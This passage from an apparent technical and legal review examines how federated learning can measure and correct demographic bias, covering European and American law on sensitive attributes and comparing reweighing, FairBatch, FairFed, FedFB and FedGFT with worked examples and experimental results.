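A second bill, also called the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. That date looks doubtful. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps in Parliament still far apart in October. In early December, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a news item from Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's talks had paused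 because of a split in its largest group, the European People's Party.

The Council's text would let companies develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent, but this would not help a developer who wants to use ethnicity to reduce disparity. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that special category data could be present in training data only if nobody had collected them on purpose. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, where this is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Attribute-aware training uses the attribute deliberately, so it would still need Article 4a or another exception.

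The Council's rules on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, could matter more to federations. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The Council kept the existing one (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*) but added a separate article on pseudonymisation. According to Cornelißen, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. They would become personal data again if that party passed them to someone who could identify those people. An organisation that processes data on another's behalf would always remain subject to the GDPR, and many servers in a federation probably have that role.

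### Whether federation solves the legal problem

Developers sometimes present federated learning as a way to use data that the law does not let them share, and it does help with sharing. Several hospitals that copied their patients' ethnicity into one database would have great difficulty meeting condition (d), while federated training lets each hospital keep this data in its own database.

The GDPR applies even when data never leave the organisation that holds them, because it defines processing to include storing, consulting and using data. A hospital that calculates a training penalty from its patients' ethnicity on its own computer is processing special category data and needs an exception from the ban on doing so.

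The organiser of the federation may also share responsibility, even though it never sees a record. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that a company running a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook for the processing of its visitors' data. The company received only anonymous statistics, but it had helped determine the purposes and means of the processing by choosing the criteria for those statistics. An organiser that instructs every client to compute a penalty from ethnicity seems to be in a similar position. If so, the partners would need an agreement on who informs the patients and who answers their requests.

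How condition (d) applies to what the clients send is less clear. Article 4a mentions neither model updates nor group counts, so the answer depends on whether these are personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed only finished models in its *Opinion 28/2024*, and said that those trained on personal data are not always anonymous. To treat a model as anonymous, the developer must show that the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

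The same test would be hard for a single client's update to meet, because the update reflects fewer people than the final model and the server may receive one every round. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office notes in its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies that such updates can indirectly expose the training data. A project therefore needs evidence of what its own updates reveal, which a lawyer cannot get from the architecture diagram.

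### Collection and use in the United States

American rules on collecting sensitive attributes vary by sector, and in lending they vary by type of loan. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Sex is therefore as restricted as race, whereas in Europe it is easier to collect lawfully. Mortgage lenders, however, must ask for race, ethnicity and sex and report the answers to the government. A federation of American banks could use those answers to measure racial disparity in mortgages, but it would usually have no such answers for car loans.

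Regulation B makes an exception for self-tests. A lender may ask for the attribute to check its own compliance with the Act, as long as it explains this purpose and tells applicants that they need not answer. This is a sound basis for an audit, but it is much less certain that a lender could also use the answers in training. Many lenders instead estimate race from surname and neighbourhood, which avoids asking applicants but misclassifies some of them.

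Even when an organization holds the attribute lawfully, the law may still restrict how a model uses it. Lipton and colleagues distinguished treatment disparity from impact disparity, which correspond to the legal doctrines of disparate treatment and disparate impact. A hiring or lending model that takes race as an input comes close to a textbook case of disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests, so employers cannot use the separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues found most accurate.

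Using the attribute only as a training signal is more contested. The finished model gives the same answer for any two applicants with the same features, but the developer chose that model with group outcomes in mind. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because very few minority candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that the law still leaves developers considerable room to consider race when designing a model. Unlike the exam, which the firefighters had already taken and whose results they had a stake in, a model in development has not yet ranked anyone.

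Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice is unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a group without sufficient justification. The doctrine has given companies a practical reason to measure disparity, but federal enforcement has largely stopped. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then set out to close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove the doctrine from Regulation B, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal funds.

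None of this repealed the employment statute, so in 2026 private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under it. States can also enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that it had failed to test its AI underwriting for disparate impact. An American company takes a risk if it stops measuring disparities because federal agencies have lost interest.

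### Whether clients have the attribute

Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2020), in *Awareness in Practice*, examined employment, credit and healthcare in the United States and found no consistent pattern in whether companies collect sensitive attributes. The law requires some companies to collect them and prohibits others from doing so, while still others collect or infer them voluntarily. Bogen and colleagues warned that methods for reducing bias might never be used outside research if companies could not obtain the attribute or hesitated to.

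Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) reported much the same from inside companies in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. They interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness. Some had no access to personal data, while others had a legal duty to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. Those in between had to work out which categories to use, how to obtain meaningful consent, and whether a private company should be inferring anyone's race. A federation adds to these difficulties. For example, if one hospital records five ethnic groups and another eighteen, they must agree on a common set before they can add up their counts.

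Organisations may overestimate how many people would refuse to answer. Haider, Schneider and colleagues (2017) surveyed American emergency clinicians and members of the public about recording patients' sexual orientation. About 78% of the clinicians expected patients to refuse to give it, but only 10% of the public said they would. Baker, Cameron and colleagues (2005) found more unease about race. About 80% of patients at a Chicago clinic agreed that health providers should collect race and ethnicity, yet 28% were distinctly uncomfortable about giving their own. Both surveys recorded only what people said they would do. Both also concerned healthcare, and a lender or an app developer cannot count on the same trust.

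Even a moderate rate of refusal to disclose the attribute can distort the measured gap if refusal depends on the outcome. Suppose a bank approves 140 of 200 majority applicants and 100 of 200 minority applicants, a statistical parity difference of −0.20. It asks for ethnicity after announcing its decisions. Among majority applicants, 80% answer whatever the outcome. Among minority applicants, 90 of the 100 approved answer, but only 50 of the 100 rejected do. The approval rates among those who answered are 70% and 64%, so the gap appears to be −0.06. Asking before the decision would avoid this error, but the bank would then have to keep the answers from its loan officers.

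### Arguments for and against collecting more

The main argument for collecting sensitive attributes more widely is that people cannot correct a disparity they cannot detect. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius examine a legal version of this argument, which is that Europe forbids ethnic discrimination but often also forbids collecting the data that would reveal it. Without such data, a rejected applicant has little chance of proving discrimination.

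However, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that storing someone's ethnicity is an intrusion even if nobody misuses it. Thieves can steal the data, and an organisation could use fairness as a pretext for collecting data it wants for other reasons. An organisation that finds a disparity may also do nothing about it. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, identify other harms that good security does not prevent, such as forcing people into categories that misdescribe them. The most serious precedents come from governments. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, describe how population records helped the German occupiers of the Netherlands find Jewish residents.

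Article 4a is a compromise between these positions, and its conditions address several of the objections, notably those about reuse and indefinite storage. It does least to address the objection that measurement may lead to nothing, because it does not require most of those who may now process the data to check for bias.

How much data it is necessary to collect also depends on the purpose. Suppose the true approval rates of two groups are 60% and 50%. A random sample of about 390 people from each group gives an audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large bank could ask that many volunteers for their ethnicity and leave everyone else's unrecorded. An audit of global fairness can spread the sample over all the clients, but an audit of local fairness needs a sample of that size at every client, and a small clinic may be unable to find enough people.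 Attribute-aware training usually needs the attribute for far more records than an audit does, so it is harder to justify as strictly necessary.

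## Correcting bias inside each client's training

A client that may lawfully use the sensitive attribute can correct bias in its own training without telling anyone how many men and women are in its records. The server averages the clients' models with FedAvg as usual, with no extra round of communication. Whether this correction is enough depends largely on how similar the clients are and whether the aim is local or global fairness.

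### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders described several ways to prepare a dataset so that a model learns less discrimination from it. Deleting the sensitive attribute is one, and changing some of the labels is another. Reweighing leaves every record as it is but makes some records count for more. A record of a person from group $s$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$W(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

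where $P$ is a share of the client's records. The top of the fraction is the share of records that would combine this group and label if the two were independent. The bottom is the share that actually does.

Suppose a client has records of 60 men, 30 with the favourable label, and 40 women, 10 with the favourable label.

| Group and label | Records | Records if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
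| Men, favourable | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Men, unfavourable | 30 | 36 | 1.2 |
| Women, favourable | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| Women, unfavourable | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |

For women with the favourable label, the weight is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6. In the weighted data, 24 of 60 men and 16 of 40 women have the favourable label, which is 40% of each group. During training, the client multiplies the error on each record by its weight, so a mistake about a woman who repaid her loan counts twice as much as the same mistake about a man who did. The weights add up to 100, the number of records, so the client's share in FedAvg stays the same.

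If a client has to delete the attribute after the correction, as the AI Act requires for ethnicity, it must also delete the weights, because a weight and a label together can reveal the group. In the example, anyone with the favourable label and a weight of 1.6 is a woman.

Reweighing equalises the groups' labels, which brings a model closer to statistical parity but may move it away from equal opportunity. *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested reweighing by sex on the pooled Adult data. The statistical parity gap fell from 0.125 to 0.052, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.054 to 0.134. Each gap is the largest distance between one group's rate and the rate for everybody, so these figures are not comparable with differences between two groups. The correction may have overshot and given women the higher true positive rate, but the gaps are unsigned, so they don't show which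 group's rate was higher.

### A penalty and a sampling rule

Reweighing happens before training starts. A client can also correct the training itself with a penalty for disparity. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues proposed the best-known one in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (2012). The client minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(D;\Theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Theta\rVert^2 + \eta\, R(D,\Theta)$$

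where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary prediction error on the dataset $D$ and $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The middle term discourages very large parameters, a common precaution against fitting accidents of the training data. The last term is the penalty for prejudice:

$$R(D,\Theta) = \sum_{i} \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} M(y \mid x_i, s_i)\, \ln \frac{\hat{P}(y \mid s_i)}{\hat{P}(y)}$$

Here $M(y \mid x_i, s_i)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$ for person $i$. $\hat{P}(y \mid s_i)$ is the average of these probabilities over that person's group, and $\hat{P}(y)$ is the average over everyone. If a group's average equals the overall average, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the group adds nothing to the penalty.

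For the 100 people above, a model might give men an average chance of 50% of the favourable label and women 25%. $R$ is then about 3.2. If the model gave both groups an average of 40%, $R$ would be zero. $R$ divided by the number of records is the amount of information that the prediction provides about the person's group. Hamman and Dutta measure disparity in the same way.

Unlike reweighing, the penalty method requires choosing a weight, $\eta$. Setting it too low leaves the disparity in place, and setting it too high makes the predictions much less accurate.

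*FairBatch*, by Roh and colleagues, changes how training selects records for each batch. Ordinary training selects them at random. To reach equal opportunity, *FairBatch* first chooses a category and then draws a random record from it. It chooses women with the favourable label with probability $\lambda$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in the previous formula), men with the favourable label with probability $P(y{=}1) - \lambda$, and people with the unfavourable label the rest of the time. In the example, these probabilities start at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the same as in random sampling.

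After each pass through the data, the client compares the model's error rate among women with the favourable label, $L_w$, with the rate among men with the favourable label, $L_m$. It then adjusts $\lambda$ by a small step $\alpha$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(L_m - L_w)$$

Suppose the model wrongly rejects 50% of these women and 20% of these men. The difference $L_m - L_w$ is negative, so $\lambda$ rises. With a step of 0.01, the next pass draws these women with probability 0.11 and these men with probability 0.29. The adjustments continue until the error rates are equal.

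This method can target a chosen measure of disparity because it responds to the model's actual errors. On the pooled Adult data, Roh and colleagues reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.054 to 0.011, while accuracy fell from 0.845 to 0.844. On COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend, the gap between men and women fell from 0.239 to 0.022, compared with 0.137 for reweighing. In a federation, however, each client would measure these error rates on its own records, which may be few and unrepresentative.

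### The first tests with federated clients

Abay, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning*, tested reweighing and the prejudice penalty in simulated federations. In the first test, they divided the Adult data among eight clients with 4,884 records each and COMPAS among five clients with 1,154 each, giving every client a similar mix of people. All the models were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability. Sex and race were among the features, so the test compared attribute-aware training with fairness-unaware training.

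The researchers measured disparity by sex and by race using four measures: the statistical parity difference, the equal opportunity difference, the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, and the ratio of the groups' rates of favourable predictions. On Adult, local reweighing brought all four within a standard fairness toolkit's acceptable range for both attributes, with about the same accuracy as before. On COMPAS, it did so for most of the measures.

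The penalty was less effective. It improved three of the four measures on Adult and half of them on COMPAS, but did not bring them into the acceptable range, and stronger penalties sharply reduced the F1 score. The penalty is also awkward to tune. The experiments used $\eta$ = 1.25 for sex and 11.5 for race on Adult, and 1.5 for sex and 0.75 for race on COMPAS. In a real federation, clients have different amounts and kinds of data, so there is no reason to expect one value to suit them all.

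Some clients may be unwilling to correct for bias, so Abay and colleagues repeated the reweighing experiment with only a subset applying weights. They reported a large reduction in disparity even when just two of the eight clients training on the Adult dataset, or one of the five training on COMPAS, reweighed their data.

That is more than one would expect from averaging alone. If two of eight equal clients reweigh, the federation in effect trains on data in which a quarter of the records are weighted. With the figures in the table above, the weighted share of favourable labels would go from 50% to 47.5% for men and from 25% to 28.75% for women, which closes exactly a quarter of the gap. The effect on decisions can be larger, because a small change in scores may move many people across the approval threshold. But Abay and colleagues did not trace the cause. They ran each experiment three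 times and put the standard deviation of their three steadier measures at about 0.2, which is as large as many of the gaps that such corrections are meant to remove. The ratio of favourable rates varied so much that they considered it unreliable in federated learning.

### Clients that hold only one group

Local reweighing has no effect at a client whose records all come from one group. If everybody is a woman, then $P(s) = 1$ and $P(s,y) = P(y)$, so

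$$W(s,y) = \frac{1 \times P(y)}{P(y)} = 1$$

for every record. The prejudice penalty also disappears, because the average for women is the average for everybody, and *FairBatch* has no second group whose error rate it could compare.

Abay and colleagues confirmed this for reweighing with two clients of 3,735 records each, one with only men's records and the other with only women's. The weights had little or no effect. When 1% of each client's records came from the other group, reweighing brought most measures into the acceptable range. It also worked with five clients of different sizes, whose shares of the disadvantaged group ranged from 50% to 90%.

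The success with 1% deserves some caution, because weights calculated from so few people depend heavily on chance. One per cent of 3,735 is about 37 people. In the Adult data, roughly 11% of women have the favourable label, an income above $50,000, so a client with 37 women would have about four such records. If it had three instead, their weight would be a third higher.

Ezzeldin and colleagues repeated the one-group test with two clients that had only women and three that had only men. Local reweighing again performed like plain FedAvg. Phones also usually hold data from only one group, but as *PrivFairFL* (2022) points out, research on group fairness often avoids this problem by assuming that every client is like a bank with both male and female customers.

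### Uneven clients

Most organisations fall between these extremes, with some members of every group but in different proportions. Ezzeldin and colleagues designed their experiments for this case. Their method also changes how the server averages the clients' models and needs coordination between clients, but they report results for ordinary FedAvg and purely local corrections too.

Ezzeldin and colleagues divided Adult and COMPAS among clients with a parameter that controls how unevenly each group is spread. In one example division of Adult at the most uneven setting, one client had 29,839 men and 128 women, and another had 203 men and 4,196 women. The first client had 83% of the records and therefore 83% of the weight in the average. At the most even setting, the clients were almost identical. They also used two datasets with natural divisions. One contains signals from wearable sensors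 on hospital staff, divided into day-shift nurses, night-shift nurses and nursing assistants, and is used to predict whether a person is more stressed than usual. The other contains 1.66 million American census records, divided into the 50 states and Puerto Rico, and is used to predict income.

The table gives the equal opportunity difference. The last column shows the best of three local methods: reweighing, *FairBatch* and a technique that transforms the features before training.

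| Data | Attribute | No correction | Local reweighing | Best local method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, most uneven | Sex | −0.174 | −0.065 | +0.052 |
| Adult, most even | Sex | −0.180 | +0.014 | +0.014 |
| COMPAS, most uneven | Race | −0.065 | −0.062 | −0.055 |
| COMPAS, most even | Race | −0.078 | −0.077 | −0.035 |
| Hospital staff | Sex | −0.199 | −0.064 | not reported |
| Census, by state | Race | −0.062 | −0.066 | not reported |

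On Adult, local reweighing almost eliminated the difference in true positive rate between men and women when the clients were alike, and removed somewhat less than two thirds of it when they were very uneven. The best local method at the uneven setting overcorrected, leaving women with the higher rate. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every Adult test. On COMPAS, reweighing did almost nothing even when the clients were nearly identical, so uneven clients cannot explain its failure there.

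The model for hospital staff was barely useful, although its result looks impressive. Its accuracy was 56.7% with and without reweighing, and always answering "not more stressed than usual" would have been right for about 53% of the records.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the corrections work. For each method, Ezzeldin and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one with the equal opportunity difference closest to zero, averaged over 20 runs. They tried three settings for plain FedAvg and twelve for *FairBatch*. The last column also reflects a choice among three methods. A real federation would have to choose its settings before seeing the final results, and would probably also consider accuracy.

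On the census data, local reweighing increased the disparity by 0.004, which is too small to count as evidence of harm but does show that the correction failed. Ezzeldin and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between states. White people made up 26% of the records in Hawaii and 96% in Vermont, and the number of records ranged from 3,064 in Wyoming to 195,665 in California.

A variation on the bank with two branches shows how such differences can defeat local reweighing. Suppose the labels are past approvals:

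| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Branch B | 1 of 10 (10%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Both | 73 of 100 | 27 of 100 |

Women do better than men in each branch but much worse overall, because most women apply to the stricter branch. If each branch reweighs its own records, branch A gives both sexes a weighted approval rate of 81%, and branch B gives both 19%. Across the bank, the weighted rate is then 74.8% for men and 25.2% for women, so the gap in the labels grows from 46 to almost 50 percentage points, even though each branch calculated its weights correctly. In the original example, where each branch approved men and women at equal rates, every weight would be 1 and reweighing would change nothing.

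### How one client's bias reaches the others

A client with little bias of its own may still receive a biased model from the federation. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied this with census data from the same 51 places, using 1,000 training records from each. They compared models that each client trained alone with a model trained on the pooled data and a FedAvg model, all without any correction for disparity. The table shows the equalised odds gap on each client's own test data, averaged over the clients.

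| Prediction task and attribute | Trained alone | Pooled data | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Public health insurance, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Public health insurance, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

For income, federated training produced larger gaps than either alternative. For insurance and employment, it reduced the gaps about as much as pooling the data did. Chang and Shokri write generally that federated learning increases bias, but their table supports this only for some tasks. The clients' mixes of groups and labels were more alike for insurance and employment than for income, which suggests that differences between clients are part of the cause. They can't be the whole cause, because the gap also grew, from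 0.219 to 0.264, in a test where the researchers distributed celebrity photographs randomly among the clients.

Average results hide differences between clients. In the income task, clients whose own models had large gaps tended to get a fairer model by joining, while those with small gaps tended to get a less fair one. To measure each client's influence, Chang and Shokri recalculated the average in each round without that client's update and measured how the gaps at the other clients changed. Updates from the most biased clients widened the gaps elsewhere, and this influence accumulated throughout training.

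Bias spread between clients through a small part of the model. In the test with sex as the sensitive attribute, 104 of the network's 1,792 parameters applied directly to that input. Local training at the most biased client made these parameters larger, so a person's sex had more effect on the prediction. The server averaged the larger values into the shared model, which every client used to start the next round. Training at the least biased client made the parameters smaller again, but the next averaging step reversed most of this reduction.

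Chang and Shokri tested the explanation by changing the trained model. Multiplying the 104 parameters by 0.1 reduced the equalised odds gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.05, while accuracy fell only from 0.785 to 0.779. Multiplying them by 10 raised the gap to 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Scaling other parameters in the same layer had little effect. This is good evidence that the 104 parameters controlled the gap in this model, but the network was small and had sex as an explicit input. In a larger model, or one without that input, the bias could be spread across more parameters.

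If biased clients are the source of the disparity, correcting their local training should help everyone. In another test, each client applied the reweighing method of Abay and colleagues. Reweighing by sex reduced the average gap between men and women from 0.198 to 0.045, and reweighing by race reduced the gap between racial groups from 0.514 to 0.367. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point. Part of the improvement came from worse performance for the majority group. Correcting for one attribute also did not reduce the gap for the other. Reweighing by sex left the racial gap at 0.521, practically the same as without correction. Clients concerned about different attributes would therefore have to agree on one or find a method that handles both.

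Chang and Shokri found that local reweighing reduced racial disparity in census data divided by state, while Ezzeldin and colleagues found that it did not. The results are compatible because Chang and Shokri measured the gap at each client, and Ezzeldin and colleagues measured it across all clients. Local reweighing uses only local counts, so it naturally works better on local gaps. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the number of racial groups (nine in one, two in the other), so the choice of measure may not be the only reason the results differ.

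### Experiments since 2025

A newer experiment with the same division into 51 places fits this explanation. In *When the Server Steps In*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several corrections with plain FedAvg and defined disparity on all clients' data together. The table shows the equalised odds gap.

| Task and attribute | FedAvg | Reweighing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.0611 | 0.0480 | −21% |
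| Employment, sex | 0.0264 | 0.0241 | −9% |
| Health, sex | 0.0561 | 0.0491 | −12% |
| Income, race | 0.3402 | 0.3660 | +8% |

Reweighing reduced all three gaps between men and women but increased the gap between racial groups. The statistical parity gap for income also fell for sex, from 0.093 to 0.079, and rose for race, from 0.208 to 0.223. A likely reason is that the ratio of men to women hardly varies between states, while the racial mix varies widely. Wang and colleagues proved a bound which implies that local and global gaps stay close when every client has a similar ratio of groups, so a correction that works in each state should also work nationally for sex, but may not for race.

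Yu and colleagues also tried adding a fairness penalty to each client's training on the income data, with sex as the attribute, and found only minor gains. This matches the weak results for the penalty in 2020. Their paper aimed to promote a server-side correction, so they had no particular reason to tune the local methods well. They also did not report the variation between their five runs, which they described as minimal. Still, their figures are further evidence that the strong results of 2020 depended on clients with similar data.

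Research has also moved to larger models and medical images. *FairFedMed* (2025) tests a fairness-oriented version of LoRA, which adapts a large model by training a small number of added parameters. On eye images, with race as the attribute, this version had the highest overall AUROC, 79.3%, and better results across racial groups than a similar version without the fairness component, whose results for each group fluctuated from client to client. Training together also gave better results than training at each of three clients alone, by 1 to 3% on average. Chang and Shokri found less encouraging results with images of skin lesions from four medical centres. Plain FedAvg was less accurate than training alone at every centre, and at one of them the accuracy gap between men and women grew from 0.06 to 0.13.

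### The missing comparison

A limited search found no experiment that ran attribute-aware, fairness-unaware and attribute-dropped training in the same federation. Abay and colleagues, Chang and Shokri, and Yu and colleagues all kept the sensitive attribute among the model's inputs, with and without the correction. Their results therefore show what the correction adds when the model already has the attribute, but not whether deleting the attribute would have worked as well.

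The nearest substitute is a test in which Chang and Shokri shrank the parameters for sex to a tenth of their size. This did about as well as local reweighing, with a gap of 0.05 and an accuracy of 0.779 against 0.045 and 0.781. However, the network had learned with sex as an input, which made proxies for sex less useful. Chang and Shokri warn that a network trained without sex might use proxies instead, but they left that case to future work. Mervič's comparison of deletion with reweighing on Adult supports the warning, but it used pooled data, and the result may not hold when models from uneven clients are averaged.

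The question is simpler for images, since an eye scan has no race column to delete. Ordinary training on images already leaves out the attribute, even though the image may contain traces of it. The gains in *FairFedMed* therefore support using a fairness-oriented method over training without the attribute, at least in that kind of task.

For tables of personal data, a fair test would use the same clients and the same rule for choosing settings for all three options, and would report signed gaps locally and globally. It should include clients whose data contain only one group. For these clients, local reweighing is the same as fairness-unaware training, so the only open question is the effect of deleting the attribute.

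## Coordinating the correction across clients

Local reweighing fails in the two-branch bank because neither branch can see that most women apply to the stricter one. Clients can correct this kind of disparity if they combine information, but each must disclose something about the groups in its records. Global reweighing uses the combined information to change the weights of records, FairFed uses it to change the weights of clients, and FedFB uses it to change the weights of groups. FedGFT uses it to add a penalty for the global gap to every client's training.

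### Global reweighing

Global reweighing applies Kamiran and Calders' formula to the federation's combined records. Before training, each client counts its records for every combination of group and label (four counts for two groups and a yes-or-no label). The server adds up the counts, calculates one weight for each combination and sends the weights back. Every client trains with the same weights, and FedAvg proceeds as usual. Abay and colleagues have the clients add noise to their counts. Ezzeldin and colleagues left out the noise to see the best the method could do.

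Suppose the two branches train on their past decisions. Of their 200 applicants, 74 are approved men, 26 refused men, 26 approved women and 74 refused women. If sex and approval were independent, each group would have 50 applicants. Approved men and refused women therefore get the weight 50/74 = 0.68, and refused men and approved women get 50/26 = 1.92. In the weighted data, the approval rate across the bank is 50% for both sexes.

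The weights balance the labels, but a model trained with them may still treat the groups unequally. A model whose only input was the branch would learn a weighted approval rate of 64% for branch A and 36% for branch B. With a threshold of 50%, it would approve everybody at A and nobody at B, and therefore 90% of the men and 10% of the women. Global reweighing has no second step to correct this, because the clients report their counts only once and never report on the model.

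### FairFed's weights for clients

In FairFed, the method of Ezzeldin and colleagues, each client corrects its own training in whatever way it likes. The method changes how much each client's model counts in the average. One round works as follows when the target is the equal opportunity difference:

1. Each client tests the current model on its own records and calculates its contribution to the global gap. The server obtains the sum by secure aggregation, along with the overall accuracy, and sends both figures back.
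2. Each client $k$ calculates the distance between the global gap and its local gap, $\Delta_k = |F_{\text{global}} - F_k|$. A client with only one group has no local gap, so it uses the distance between its accuracy and the overall accuracy.
3. The server obtains the average distance by secure aggregation and sends it back. Each client updates its own weight.
4. Each client multiplies its newly trained parameters by its weight. The server learns only the sum of the weighted parameters and the sum of the weights, and divides one by the other.

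The update in the third step is

$$v_k \leftarrow v_k - \beta\,(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)$$

where $v_k$ is the client's weight and $\bar\Delta$ is the average distance. The weights start at the FedAvg values, $n_k/n$. A client whose distance is below average gains weight, and one whose distance is above average loses it.

The server sums the clients' contributions from the first step to get the global gap, which no client can see. For statistical parity in the two-branch bank, branch A divides its 8 approved women by the 100 women in the federation and its 72 approved men by the 100 men, so its contribution is 0.08 − 0.72 = −0.64. Branch B contributes 0.18 − 0.02 = +0.16, and the sum is −0.48, the correct global gap. To calculate their contributions, the branches need the federation's totals, which the server collects once before training. For equal opportunity, the totals cover only people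 with the favourable label.

The fairness budget $\beta$ controls how quickly the weights change. At $\beta$ = 0, FairFed is the same as FedAvg. Suppose three clients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and distances of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30. The average distance is 0.113. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the third client's weight falls from 0.2 to 0.181. With $\beta$ = 1, the value used in most of the experiments, it falls to 0.013. If the distances stayed the same, the next update would make this weight negative, so an implementation needs to add a lower limit to the formula. In a test with five clients, Ezzeldin and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ brought the equal opportunity difference closer to zero but reduced accuracy.

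FairFed gives more weight to clients whose gaps are close to the global gap, whether or not those gaps are small. If the global gap is −0.30 and most clients are close to that figure, a client with no gap loses weight. The method therefore depends on the clients' own corrections to reduce the gap. For example, with nearly identical clients on the Adult data, FairFed combined with a feature-transforming technique left an equal opportunity difference of −0.187, compared with −0.180 for plain FedAvg.

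### The limit of local correction, and FedFB's weights for groups

In *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021) studied how much local correction with FedAvg can achieve in theory. They assumed that clients have equal amounts of data and that each knows its true data distribution, so there is no sampling error. Each client sets a limit on its own statistical parity gap. Local correction with FedAvg then amounts to finding the most accurate shared model that meets every client's limit. Training on pooled data instead sets a single limit on the global gap.

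Pooled training can always bring the global gap to zero. Zeng and colleagues proved that if the share of each group differs between clients, there are data distributions for which local correction with FedAvg cannot do so, whatever tolerances the clients choose. In the two-branch bank, for example, the most accurate model may approve far more people at branch A even with a tolerance of zero at both branches, which leaves a global gap if the groups are split unevenly between the branches. A model that refused everybody would have no gap, but training for accuracy would not normally select it. The result holds only for some distributions, so it does not imply that local correction will fail in any particular federation.

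They also compared FedAvg with a more private arrangement, in which each client trains a fair model alone and the federation combines the finished models' predictions. FedAvg's repeated averaging can achieve a smaller gap, even when every client has the same share of each group. In one example with two clients, combining predictions could not reduce the gap below about 0.21.

FedFB, the method they built in response, runs a version of *FairBatch* across the federation. For statistical parity, it works like this:

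1. The clients train with a weight for each combination of group and label.
2. They calculate their contributions to the difference in approval rates between the groups, using the model's errors in each group.
3. The server adds up the contributions by secure aggregation. If men have the higher approval rate, it increases the weight of refused men and reduces that of approved men. For women it does the opposite.
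4. The server sends out the new weights with the averaged model.

The server can repeat this every round or every few rounds. Unlike global reweighing, FedFB responds to the model's predictions, so it can keep adjusting if balancing the labels was not enough.

Zeng and colleagues tested FedFB on Adult, divided unevenly between two clients. They measured the largest difference between any group's approval rate and the overall rate. This gap was 0.153 with FedAvg, 0.123 with *FairBatch* at each client, 0.028 with FedFB and 0.010 with pooled training. Accuracy fell from 0.829 with FedAvg to 0.804 with FedFB. On COMPAS, however, *FairBatch* at each client had a smaller gap than FedFB (0.059 against 0.086), although it was slightly less accurate. A proof about the smallest achievable gap evidently isn't enough to predict which method will do better on a small dataset.

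### FedGFT's penalty for the global gap

Wang and colleagues proposed FedGFT, which includes the global gap directly in what the federation minimises:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} L_k(\theta) + \lambda\, J\big(F(\theta)\big)$$

$L_k$ is the prediction error at client $k$, $F$ is the size of the global gap, and $J$ is a function that grows with the gap, such as its square. Although the global gap is not an average of the local gaps, Wang and colleagues proved that it is a weighted average of figures $F_k$, which each client can calculate separately once it knows the federation's group totals. These figures are FairFed's contributions on a different scale. In the two-branch bank, they are −1.28 for branch A and +0.32 for branch B, with an average of −0.48.

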